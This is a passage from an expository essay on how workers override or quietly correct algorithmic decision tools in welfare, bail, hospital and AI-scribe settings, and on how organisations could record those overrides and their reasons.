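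Vaid's simulation changed patients' outcomes, but a worker who edits the inputs also corrupts the record. Evidence on the size of that effect is lacking, but an example shows how it could happen. Suppose a housing tool's form covers illness but not violence, and caseworkers tick "serious health problem" for clients who are fleeing a violent partner. Of 1,000 clients with that box ticked, 800 are ill and 200 are not. Within a year, 30% of the ill clients and 60% of the others are homeless again, a total of 360 people. A tool retrained on these records will put the risk for ill clients at 36% instead of 30%. It will still have no data on violence, so a new caseworker who fills in the form truthfully will get a low score for a client in danger.

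The benefits agency's records would be even worse for developers who train a tool to reproduce past decisions, because the 190 mistaken overrides would become examples of correct decisions. If the developers then tested the old tool against the same records, it would score 100%.

ACP Internist reports that most suggested remedies for contaminated data depend on knowing when a prediction influenced a decision, and Vaid wants hospitals to track the patients concerned. A log of clicks would not be enough if some staff accept a recommendation on the screen and then do something else.

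### When agreement passes for accuracy

A manager who cannot check outcomes can still see the agreement rate, and may treat it as a measure of quality. In the benefits agency with editable forms, the agreement rate is 100%, although the tool is 95% accurate. If the software stored the tool's first outputs, the rate would be 95.1%. That is close to the tool's true accuracy only because workers missed about as many errors (200) as they wrongly changed correct outputs (190).

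A manager who rewarded agreement would choose the less accurate of two other offices with the same tool. In that office, the workers accept every output, so the agreement rate is 100% and there are 500 errors. In the more accurate office, they correct every wrong output and leave the rest alone, so the agreement rate is 95% and there are no errors.

Agreement is also a poor measure of influence. Judges in Dane County matched the bail tool's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they had not seen it and in 75.5% when they had, a little above the 70% reported in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of the trial. Most of this agreement would have occurred without the tool.

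Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, treat a fall in overrides as their main sign of success. The language model Qwen 2.5 proposed diagnoses for 6,689 cardiovascular cases from a Boston hospital's 2001–2012 records. They report that the override rate fell from 87.64% to 33.29% and present this as growing acceptance by clinicians.

A formula, not a clinician, accepted or rejected each of these diagnoses. It added weighted scores for the model's stated confidence, the similarity between its diagnosis and the one in the records, and the length of its answer. A total below a set threshold counted as an override. The paper attributes the fall in overrides to repeated tuning of the thresholds and scoring.

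The formula can accept a diagnosis that barely resembles the recorded one. When the model rates its own explanation as highly transparent, the weights are 0.5 for confidence, 0.3 for similarity and 0.2 for length, and the threshold is 0.55. Take a confidence score of 0.9, a similarity of 0.1, which is the lowest the formula allows, and an answer of the preferred length:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68

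Yu and colleagues penalised wrong acceptances more heavily than overrides when they chose the thresholds, and they call for clinical testing. But a lower override rate produced by tuning a formula is not evidence that the diagnoses improved or that doctors trusted them more. A hospital manager who read only the summary could easily mistake the 33.29% figure for a measurement of how doctors behave.

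### How common the blind spot is

Published research on medical AI seldom reports what staff did with the outputs. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, examined 275 publications from 2017 to April 2026 and found verified measurements of workflow, process or human response in only 13 (4.7%). Another 249 described a real-world setting without any such measurement. Xu and colleagues list override rates, alert acceptance and the time staff took to act among the figures that are often missing.

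The 4.7% figure could be too low or too high. Of the 275 publications, 169 were reviews, which might not be expected to contain new measurements. Even if all 13 were among the 106 original studies, the share would be only about 12%. Xu and colleagues worked largely from titles and abstracts, with checks on selected records, so they may have missed figures that appeared only in the full text. However, their selection favoured publications that mentioned deployment or prospective trials, so the share across the whole literature could be lower. Studies that reported an override rate would normally have taken it from a log, which leaves out overrides made through edited forms or borrowed barcodes.

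A much larger figure comes from research on chatbots. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and found some kind of failure in about 63% of them. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The user visibly reacted in 12%, and the other 9% were mixed. A company that relied on complaints and corrections to monitor its chatbot would have missed most of its failures.

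The 79% figure should not be applied to casework, because most of the conversations were a single message and a reply, which left the user no later turn in which to object. In longer conversations, the share of failures without a sign was 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old questions. Failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%. The great majority were still invisible, but no user saw the new answers, so nobody could have complained.

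A chatbot user can leave, whereas a caseworker has to do something about the family in front of her. Her decision usually goes into a database, which should make some disagreements easier to find than in a chat. But unlike an anonymous chatbot user, she may have reasons to hide her disagreement, such as a manager's target or a ministry that inspects every change.

The chatbot figure also combines users who failed to notice a mistake with users who noticed and said nothing. In the benefits agency, the first group corresponds to the 200 wrong outputs that caseworkers missed, and the second to the 300 they fixed by editing the form. All 500 would be invisible by Potts and Sudhof's definition, because none would have produced an overt sign. The difference matters to the applicants, since 300 of them got the right decision.

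Logs from teams of AI agents show what an evaluator can find when every step is recorded. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, studied 1,828 runs in which several agents worked together on tasks such as mathematics problems and web searches. Of the 258 successful runs, 140 (54.3%) contained at least one error, for a total of 225 errors. The agents corrected or worked around 97 of these, sometimes by repairing one another's work, and another 51 went uncorrected without spoiling the final answer. An evaluator who saw only the final answers would have counted 258 successes and missed all 225 errors.

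## Why local fixes do not reach the organisation, and how they wear out

Nurses who fix a failure on a hospital ward seldom leave a log, unlike the AI agents in Huang's study, so researchers have to watch them work to find their fixes. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) drew on 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, most of which they chose for their reputation for excellent nursing.

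Of the 194 failures observed, 28 were errors, such as preparing a patient for a colonoscopy she did not need. The other 166 were problems, in which something the nurse needed was missing or something got in the way of the task. A nurse ran into a problem about every hour and a half.

### Fixing the case and fixing the cause

One nurse ran out of clean linen on a night shift and took some from another ward. Tucker and Edmondson call this first-order problem solving, because it lets the worker finish the task but does not address the cause. Second-order problem solving also addresses the cause. In one example, an inexperienced intensive care nurse moved a sleeping two-year-old to a cancer ward in a specialised bed that intensive care needed back. The cancer nurse returned the bed and also telephoned the intensive care manager. She began by saying, "I don't want to get anyone in trouble," and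 explained what had happened so that it would not happen again.

Calls like hers were rare. Nurses dealt with 93% of the problems, or about 154, without telling anyone or looking into the cause. Tucker and Edmondson classed the other 7% of responses as second-order, a label that required only that the nurse draw attention to the problem. Some nurses may have mentioned a problem later, when nobody was observing them, but probably not often enough to change the result much.

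An override of a wrong output is usually a first-order fix too. A call worker who recommends a visit despite a falsely low risk score protects one family, but the next family's score may be just as wrong. In Allegheny County, this went on for two and a half years. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) dates the repair of the county's software fault to February 2019, more than two years after call workers first told surveyors that some scores looked wrong.

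### Why good staff can slow an organisation's learning

The nurses were not lazy or careless. Nine out of ten of those observed for a whole shift stayed afterwards, unpaid, for an average of 45 minutes. The Harvard Gazette (2002) reported that the most experienced nurses were especially good at getting round obstacles. Tucker told the paper that giving each patient the right care took all the nurses' effort, "so there's nothing left over".

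Tucker and Edmondson blame the lack of learning on practices that hospitals usually regard as strengths. Nurses learn to take personal responsibility for the problems they meet, which encourages them to solve each one alone. Efficient staffing leaves them no time to do more than that. Hospitals also want wards to run without close supervision, so the manager who could get another department to change its routine is often absent. Of the 12 nurses interviewed, 70% believed their manager expected them to work through daily disruptions on their own.

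Staying silent can also be sensible for the individual. Suppose a recurring shortage takes five minutes a month from each of 40 nurses, and reporting it properly takes 20 minutes. Even if the report is certain to work, the nurse who makes it needs four months to get her time back. If only one report in five leads to a change, she needs 20 months on average. Even at those odds, the hospital would recover the reporting time in about two weeks, because a successful report saves it 200 minutes a month, while the nurse who does all the work saves only five.

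Quiet fixes had a cost that nobody was tracking. Nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to failures, which Tucker and Edmondson valued at $256,000 a year for a 200-bed hospital. Most of the nurses who discussed working around obstacles enjoyed it, which probably made them more likely to do it again. Tucker and Edmondson also argue that the constant effort leads to burnout, and that exhausted nurses are even less likely to look into the causes of failures. They base this on interviews and did not follow nurses over time. One nurse had watched colleagues give up on suggesting changes because no one seemed to listen.

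### How a workaround becomes routine

After enough quiet fixes, people may stop noticing that they are departing from procedure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, but engineers found damage after an early flight, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. As more shuttles returned safely with damaged rings, the engineers came to expect the damage. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers mostly followed their organisation's procedures, so they had little reason to think they were doing anything wrong.

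After a run of good results, a workaround can seem safer than the evidence shows. If it causes serious harm once in every 500 uses, a worker has an 82% chance of using it 100 times without seeing any harm. A new colleague who learns the workaround from her may not know that it departs from the procedure.

Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) explains how such habits can endanger people elsewhere. In April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Under written orders, fighters had to check the no-fly zone before any other aircraft entered, but helicopters routinely went in earlier because their missions required it. The helicopters were also using a different radio frequency from the fighters and a different identification code from the one the fighter pilots checked. Snook called the gradual separation of local practice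 from written procedure practical drift. The drift caused no trouble while the helicopter and fighter crews worked apart, but when they met, the fighter pilots expected everyone to be following the orders.

Developers who train a model on an agency's records are in much the same position as the fighter pilots, because they assume staff fill in the form as the manual says. A pharmacist who trusts the barcode system may likewise not know that nurses scan copies of wristbands.

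### AI scribes and corrections made one note at a time

AI scribes regularly make small errors that doctors have to fix. The software listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor edits and signs. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024, when 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes. The doctors rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18%, invented statements in 11.5%, and real but wrongly included or misattributed statements in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), an error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft contained an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not planned. Newer scribes may well make fewer mistakes.

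*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But each correction protects only the patient whose note was corrected, unless somebody collects the corrections and acts on them.

At Davis, the information about what doctors had changed was scattered:

| Who | What they could see | What they lacked |
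|---|---|---|
| Doctor | The draft and her own corrections | Other doctors' corrections |
| Vendor | How many words each doctor changed | Why she changed them |
| Hospital | Averages for individual doctors, and figures for 960 single notes | Figures for the other 6,585 notes |
| Next clinician to treat the patient | The signed note | Any sign of what the draft had got wrong |

Even a complete set of word counts would have been a poor guide to the software's errors. In a 400-word note, deleting the five words "start aspirin for ankle pain" changes 1.25% of the text, while rewording a harmless 80-word paragraph could change 20%. Doctors found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated, but they edited 85% of the 960 notes for which the hospital had figures, so many of those edits were probably matters of taste.

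Clinicians also edit for other reasons. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Some had corrected mistakes, such as a draft that gave a patient a spouse's transplant history. Others added details that insurers require, or cut notes that were too long. Several complained that the software turned a possible diagnosis into a definite one. But one clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling lupus out, as legal protection in case the patient turned out to have it. Anyone who saw only the edited text would struggle to tell whether a clinician was correcting the software or guarding against a lawsuit.

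Researchers can learn more by comparing drafts with signed notes and inferring the overrides from the differences. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, eight people coded the edits from 200 consultations. Orders for tests and procedures were edited most often (40.0%), followed by symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%). A vendor could use such results to decide what to fix first, but few hospitals can spare eight people to do this coding.

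Asking doctors directly takes less work, and the Davis pilot's survey took a median of 38 seconds per note. The 31 doctors, all volunteers, were expected to rate 20 notes each, but they completed only 356 of the 620 ratings despite regular reminders. Lack of time cannot fully explain this, since the entire task would have taken most of them less than 15 minutes. Perhaps, like the nurses, they felt that the job was finished once the patient's note was right.

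In *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, an opinion article, Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) call clinician oversight a "fragile safeguard". A doctor who checks an automated scribe's drafts at the end of the day has to remember what several similar patients said. If the clinic bought the scribe to save time, careful checking can look like a waste of that time. Mistakes that get through become work for people who were not at the consultation. For example, a scribe might record a treatment that doctor and patient only discussed as one they agreed on, leaving a secretary to wonder why nobody has ordered it.

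Some clinicians describe this pressure themselves. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions from 2023 to 2025. One contributor thought that a system which rewards productivity above all else discourages proofreading. Another admitted that careful review doesn't always happen. Nobody verified these accounts, and people with strong opinions are more likely to post, so the accounts are evidence that the problem exists but not of how common it is.

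### Patchwork

Fox and colleagues (2023) found similar repair work at two American waste-handling sites, where workers constantly adjusted, restarted and repaired robots. *Patchwork* defines its title term as human labour in the space between "what AI purports to do and what it actually accomplishes".

*Generative AI & Changing Work* (2025) summarises the forms that Fox and colleagues identified. Workers may fill in for a machine that breaks down, supervise one that is supposed to run by itself, or help one adapt to changing conditions such as the weather. In Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025), one of the patchwork researchers describes recycling sorters who pick out objects by hand when a robotic arm jams, and airport janitors who mop up water that cleaning robots spill.

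Much of this work is not an override, since mopping a floor doesn't change anybody's decision, but it can mislead a manager in the same way. *AI and Essential Labor* (Spektor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) found that a recycling plant had to run an average of one extra day a month because of problems with its machines. If the plant's accounts record that day only as wages and electricity, the machines will look cheaper than they are.

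Some repairs do reach the developers. According to Roosevelt Forward, government workers who spot mistranslations in benefit and permit applications supply knowledge used to improve the models. A corrected translation is easy to reuse because it contains both the error and the right answer. When a worker mops up a spill, however, the robot's maker learns nothing from it unless somebody reports it.

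### How hidden safety wears out

Protection that depends on particular people can disappear when they leave. Imagine an office of ten caseworkers with equal caseloads, whose tool produces 500 wrong outputs a year. Four veterans catch 80% of the wrong outputs they see, and six newer colleagues catch 30%, so 250 errors get through. If newcomers who also catch 30% replace the veterans, 350 get through. Uncaught errors rise by 40% although the tool has not changed. A manager with no record of the overrides would probably look for the cause in the software.

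Cheng and Chouldechova tested whether experience mattered in Allegheny County, using 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. They classed call workers as senior if they had worked there before the risk tool arrived and as junior if they started afterwards. Workers in both groups also needed at least 300 referrals in each applicable period. They classed everyone else as temporary. The estimates below compare otherwise similar referrals, and the last row leaves out those with a mandatory flag.

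| | Senior | Junior | Temporary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of workers | 11 | 16 | 49 |
| Rise in the chance of an investigation for each extra point on the score (percentage points) | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Rise when the displayed score was too low, compared with a correct score (percentage points) | 13.8 | 14.8 | 14.0 |

Junior workers' decisions followed the score more closely than senior workers' did, but the difference was modest. Between the lowest score and the highest, the chance of an investigation rose by about 21 percentage points for junior workers and 15 for senior ones. If a fault lowered every score by five points, these estimates would imply about 56 fewer investigations per 1,000 referrals among junior workers and 40 among senior ones, assuming that the score itself causes the change in investigation rates. Senior workers also investigated more families at almost every score.

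Following the score more closely isn't necessarily worse. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of what happened to the children, and a junior worker who relies on an accurate score may make better decisions than a senior worker who doesn't. Temporary staff did not differ significantly from senior workers, so experience cannot be the only explanation.

The last row fits less well with the idea that an office becomes less safe when its veterans leave. De-Arteaga and colleagues had suggested that experience from before the tool helped staff compensate for its faulty scores, but people hired after its introduction compensated just as well. Both groups could read the families' records, which may have mattered more than years of service. The junior workers could also ask senior colleagues, so these data cannot rule out that an office with no veterans left would do worse.

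Skills can fade even if nobody leaves. Preston and colleagues point out that writing a note helps a trainee decide what matters and reason towards a diagnosis. A trainee who only edits drafts gets less of this practice, and may later find it harder to notice what a draft has left out. This plausibly extends Bainbridge's point about factory operators, but Preston and colleagues cite no measured decline in trainees' skills.

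Heavier workloads have a quicker effect. *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery* (Lee, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 15 surgeons and other clinicians at a teaching hospital and about 100 hours of observation there. Some clinicians habitually corrected errors in patients' notes and others let minor ones stand, but on busy shifts the habitual correctors also let more minor errors stand. One surgeon knew that a note wrongly said a patient's skin had been closed with staples, but didn't correct it or tell its author because there wasn't time. These notes came from people and templates rather than AI. Senior surgeons tended to accept more errors than junior ones, which is another reason not to assume that experience always makes people more vigilant.

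A scribe can add to the workload it was meant to reduce. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor with 20 patients a day would spend 90 minutes editing. If the clinic decides that the scribe has freed enough time for four more patients, she needs another 18 minutes for editing, plus time for the consultations, and the easiest way to find that time is to edit less.

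Managers may also cut posts that look unnecessary because the work is hidden. Spektor and colleagues mention an airport employee whose job was to follow the cleaning robots and restart them. A manager who saw only clean floors and working robots could easily conclude that the robots no longer needed anyone to look after them. Unpaid work has the same effect on a hospital ward. If nine out of every ten nurses stay 45 minutes late, the hospital gets almost seven hours of free work for every ten nurses, nearly a full shift. A manager who counts only paid hours will think the ward has enough staff.

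### Who takes the blame

When protection fails, the worker who was supposed to provide it is the most visible person to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, an operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with.

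Doctors who use AI scribes are in a similar position. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* states that the clinician "remains fully responsible for what is signed". The scribe it describes once turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into the Dutch word for plant care, which any doctor would notice. It also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology note after the patient had talked about cancer treatment. The cardiologists using the scribe caught that too, but a tired colleague might have signed the note and become responsible for the advice.

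Suppose a doctor discovers such a mistake a week after signing. She can amend the note quietly, which protects the patient, or report the software's error and reveal that she missed it. If many doctors choose the first option, the hospital will hear about mistakes like the plant care one but not about the plausible ones that got past a human check, which it most needs to know about. Elish's case studies don't measure how often this happens. The nurses' interviews do suggest that the fear of exposure is real, because speaking up about a problem could make a nurse look incompetent.

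Making a doctor responsible for a medical record doesn't give them the time or memory they need to check it. Someone still has to answer for the record, and a doctor with no responsibility for it might check even less. Preston and colleagues cite research across several industries suggesting that neither training nor accountability is a workable cure for overreliance on automation.

### The case for leaving adaptations alone

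Safety researchers of the resilience school would object to treating all this as decay. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), Erik Hollnagel argued that complex work usually goes well because people keep adjusting it to conditions that no procedure covers. The same kinds of adjustment occasionally combine to cause an accident. An organisation that investigates only accidents will see the adjustments as violations and try to stop them. It may then have more accidents, because those adjustments kept the work going.

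If a hospital banned nurses from borrowing linen from other wards without improving its supplies, it would leave patients in dirty beds. Similarly, locking the benefits agency's editable form would prevent more corrections than mistakes.

This is a strong argument for finding out what workarounds are for before cracking down on them. It is a weaker reason to trust them, because the person who adapts usually sees only part of the result. The nurse who took the linen did not see the other ward run short. The helicopter crews over Iraq had also adapted sensibly to their own missions.

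Sohn and colleagues found helpful and dangerous adaptations among the same drivers. They interviewed 16 drivers from a South Korean ride-pooling service, in which software decides the route and the order of stops. Passengers complained to drivers about the software's detours, and passengers' ratings counted towards drivers' evaluations. Some drivers took shortcuts or let passengers out near the official stop, and one sped to make up for accumulated delays.

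A log of route deviations would record the shortcut but not the reason for it, and could miss the speeding. Sohn and colleagues want companies to recognise such work without turning it into another performance measure. If the company disciplined drivers for every deviation in the log, a driver running late would be less likely to be disciplined for speeding along the official route than for taking the shortcut.

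## Recording overrides: designs, laws and costs

Override logs in offices and hospitals, like a log of drivers' shortcuts, usually lack the reason for the override and its outcome. They may also lack the worker's original inputs.

### The fields of a useful record

In the housing example, the tool's form covers illness but not violence. A client fleeing a violent partner scores 6 and needs 8 to qualify, so the caseworker ticks "serious health problem" to raise the score to 8. An ordinary database would keep only the final score and the referral. A fuller record would have seven fields.

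| Field | Entry in this case | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as first entered | Serious health problem: no | Software |
| Inputs as later changed | Changed to "yes" four minutes after the first score | Software |
| Output shown | 6, then 8 | Software |
| Decision taken | Accepts the second score | Caseworker, in the normal course of work |
| Alternative chosen | Housing referral, where the first score meant the waiting list | Software, from the case file |
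| Short reason | "Violent partner. Form has no question about it" | Caseworker |
| Later outcome | Still housed after a year | Software, from later records |

If the software saves a copy of the form each time someone runs the tool, the caseworker only has to do extra work to record the reason. Even if she left the reason blank, an evaluator could see that she had gone back to the form after seeing a score of 6 and infer the override.

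The record that Singh and colleagues proposed in April 2026 has most of these fields. They consider a modification the most informative of the clinician's three possible responses (accept, modify or reject). For example, a doctor who halves a recommended dose shows that the drug was right and the dose too high.

They want clinicians to respond in one or two clicks, because they think even ten seconds per response would be intolerable. They estimate that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients receives 400 to 600 recommendations a week. Responding to 500 would take 83 minutes a week at ten seconds each, or 17 minutes at two seconds each. But two clicks allow only a menu choice such as "patient preference", and most menus would have no option matching the caseworker's note about the missing question.

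The proposal also has no field for inputs that someone has changed, so it would miss overrides made by editing a patient's details.

Singh and colleagues report no test of the design, which grew out of work on a single clinical platform, and they describe validation as "underway". They acknowledge that storing the outcome does not settle whether an override was right, since a patient admitted to hospital after a doctor rejects a recommendation might have been admitted anyway. A system that learns from overrides may also stop making a sound recommendation because clinicians dislike it, and there would then be no new overrides from which to discover the mistake.

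### What happens when a reason is compulsory

For years, hospitals have asked doctors on a large scale why they override alerts from prescribing software. The software shows an alert when a doctor orders a drug that may trigger a patient's allergy or interact with their other medicines. The doctor can cancel the order, change it or override the alert, often by picking a reason from a menu.

Doctors override most medication alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled earlier studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated an override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Override rates were higher still in two sets of hospital data from 2023. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*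 reports that staff overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts.

Requiring a reason for every override produces very little information when there are millions of overrides. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers two hospitals in Riyadh, where doctors overrode 4.2 million alerts between June 2015 and December 2017. The software required a reason each time, but its menu included "no overridden reason selected", which accounted for 37.7% of the answers. Another 43.4% were "physician approved override", which only repeats that the doctor overrode the alert. Doctors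 could also type a reason, but 68% of the 13,461 typed entries were nonsense, such as "Gjgfh".

Even empty answers take time. If each of those 4.2 million overrides took five seconds, the doctors spent almost 5,900 hours on them in 31 months.

Other recorded reasons are untrue. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked overrides of drug interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011 at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. In 121 of the overrides they judged appropriate, the doctor had promised to monitor the patient as the alert recommended. The patients' charts showed this monitoring in only 43 cases (35.5%). Some of the other doctors may have meant to monitor and forgotten, but an evaluator who relied on the recorded reasons would have counted as monitored 78 patients whose charts showed no monitoring.

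An organisation that relies on such reasons can miss signs that its alerts are unnecessary, as the Birmingham data show. Three stock answers made up 87% of the reasons given there, the most common being "Interaction noted, will take precautions". Doctors told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect a false alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. Only 0.4% of the reasons were that the allergy information was wrong. Yet in 52% of all alerts, the patient had already received the same drug after the allergy was recorded. This suggests that many of the alerts were unnecessary, though it doesn't prove that the drug was safe for every patient. The hospital's records of the drugs it had given were a better guide to unnecessary alerts than the reasons its doctors selected.

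Free-text comments can be more useful when there are fewer of them. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers a blood pressure alert for patients with kidney disease. The alert appeared 1,243 times, and users overrode it 59.6% of the time and typed 98 comments. Common themes were that the patient could not tolerate the recommended medicine, that another doctor was responsible for the decision and that the alert disrupted the visit. Each of these reasons calls for a different change to the alert.

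### How many overrides are appropriate

An override can be right even if the person who made it gave no reason. Doctors in the Harvard practices marked 80 overrides as "other" without explaining them, and the reviewers found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of these.

Slight and colleagues judged 68.2% of the 496 overrides they sampled to be appropriate. This rate probably isn't typical of the practices as a whole, because they drew the sample from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. In Riyadh, two pharmacists judged 79% of 307 sampled overrides appropriate, but only 43% of those for newly recorded drug allergies. In a pilot with 92 other alerts, while they were still developing their criteria, they judged 59% of the overrides appropriate.

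Estimates of how often overrides are appropriate vary too widely for an average to mean much. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that between 29.4% and 100% of overrides were appropriate. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, between 3.2% and more than 90% of overrides were inappropriate. Much of the variation must come from the type of alert and the reviewers' standards. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan's review examined patient outcomes.

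An override does not always mean that the alert failed. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may override an alert while prescribing, then respond to it by stopping one of the drugs or ordering an ECG. The log counts this as a rejection, although the warning worked. The log can also be incomplete. A manual check of 65 overridden alerts from the study of 850,672 alerts found about eight that did not match because alerts were missing from the patient's chart.

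These results are a reason to collect the automatic fields every time but ask for an explanation only occasionally. If the Riyadh hospitals had asked for a proper explanation of one override in 50, and each had taken a minute to write, doctors would have spent about 1,400 hours instead of 5,900 and produced 85,000 explanations. The hospitals could also have asked doctors to explain some acceptances, so that disagreeing did not always mean more typing, as it does for Home Office staff. No one has tested whether doctors would write something better than "Gjgfh" if asked less often.

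### Measuring overrides without asking the worker

Other methods do not rely on workers' accounts of their own decisions. One of the most rigorous is to withhold the output at random, as in the Dane County bail trial. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court commissioners who decide bail there received a printout with the score and a recommendation in about half of cases. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* notes that they did not have to follow the recommendation.

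The tool made a recommendation even in cases where nobody saw it, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could compare recommendations with decisions in both groups. When the tool recommended cash bail, commissioners released the defendant without cash bail in 48% of cases if they had seen the recommendation, and in 57% if they had not. In most of the cases behind the 48% figure, commissioners would probably have made the same decision without any advice, so the figure does not measure how often they considered the tool's advice and rejected it. The recommendation changed the result for roughly eight defendants in every 100.

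The trial could also detect effects that no override log would contain. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (2020), Greiner, Halen and colleagues found that bail types and amounts varied much less among the cases with a printout. Among the first year's 2,262 arrests, they found no significant difference in missed court dates, new arrests or days in jail between cases with and without a printout.

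Random withholding does not show why a commissioner disagreed, or whether any particular decision was right. Commissioners who see the score in half their cases may also start to imitate it in the rest, which would make the score's effect look smaller. The method is also slow: the interim report had only about a fifth of the eventual data, and the summary of the final report, by Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, is dated January 2024, more than six years after the trial began. In a hospital, random withholding would also raise an ethical problem, since some patients would go without a warning that might have helped them.

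When a sepsis alert prompts staff to prevent the deterioration it predicted, the alert can look false afterwards. A hospital can avoid part of this problem by running a new tool silently before anyone uses it, storing its outputs beside the normal record without displaying them. Nurses will still treat sepsis they spot themselves, however, so some correct alerts will still look wrong. Silent running also can't measure how staff will respond to the alerts, because they never see them.

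Comparing successive versions of the inputs is much cheaper. Suppose caseworkers change 200 housing forms after seeing a score, and 160 of the changes raise it. If changes made before the first score would raise and lower it about equally often, correcting typing errors is unlikely to explain why most of the later changes raise it. But caseworkers might recheck only the forms of clients who had just missed the threshold, and find real mistakes. The comparison also misses cases where a caseworker coaches the client before entering anything.

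Expert reviewers can examine a sample of cases in depth, as the pharmacists in Riyadh did. This is the most direct way to judge whether an override was right, and it can recover reasons that nobody selected from a menu. But it depends on what is in the file, so a nurse who acted on how a patient looked may seem to have had no reason. A sample drawn only from logged overrides will also miss unrecorded ones, so reviewers need to look at apparent agreements too, which are often far more numerous.

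Observers can find practices that leave no record, such as scanning a copied wristband, and ask about them, but they are less likely to see rare ones. If a dangerous override happens once in every 500 hours of work, Tucker and Edmondson's 239 hours of watching nurses would have given them about a 38% chance of seeing one. People may also follow the procedure more carefully while someone is watching.

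Confidential reporting can capture rare events. The best-known model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe a hazard or mistake to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the report. The FAA generally can't use a report to punish the person who sent it, and it may waive a penalty for someone who reports a violation promptly.

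A hospital or benefits agency could set up something similar with an outside body. The reports would include explanations that people would never put in a case file, and might reveal that a whole office was using the same workaround. Nobody could calculate an override rate from them, because the number of people who stay silent is unknown. Removing names also makes it harder to link a report to the patient's outcome or to correct the patient's record.

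The FAA's waiver is also limited to inadvertent violations. A caseworker who ticks the wrong box to get a client housed has acted deliberately, so a system that copied the waiver word for word would not protect her. An agency that wanted her to report the override would have to offer broader protection than the FAA does, without also protecting someone who falsified a form for a friend.

### What social workers asked for

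In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 child welfare call workers and supervisors in Allegheny County about ten possible design changes to the county's risk tool, most of them shown as sketches.

One sketch let workers add or remove information and see how the score changed. All eight people who saw it thought it would help. They believed the tool gave too much weight to dead relatives and people no longer in the child's life, and they wanted to leave them out. One supervisor asked how to balance a father's jail term ten years ago against his productive life now.

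This would make changing inputs an official procedure. Two call workers suggested showing the supervisor both the original and the adjusted score, and a supervisor proposed a text box in which workers would have to justify the change. The people who would have to fill in the record described above therefore suggested most of it themselves.

Staff also wanted to know which facts had raised a score, partly so they could defend disagreeing with it. Knowing those facts would make a written reason easier to produce and more useful. A worker who knows that a score is high because of an uncle's record can explain that the uncle moved away, while one who sees only the number 17 can write little more than that it seems too high.

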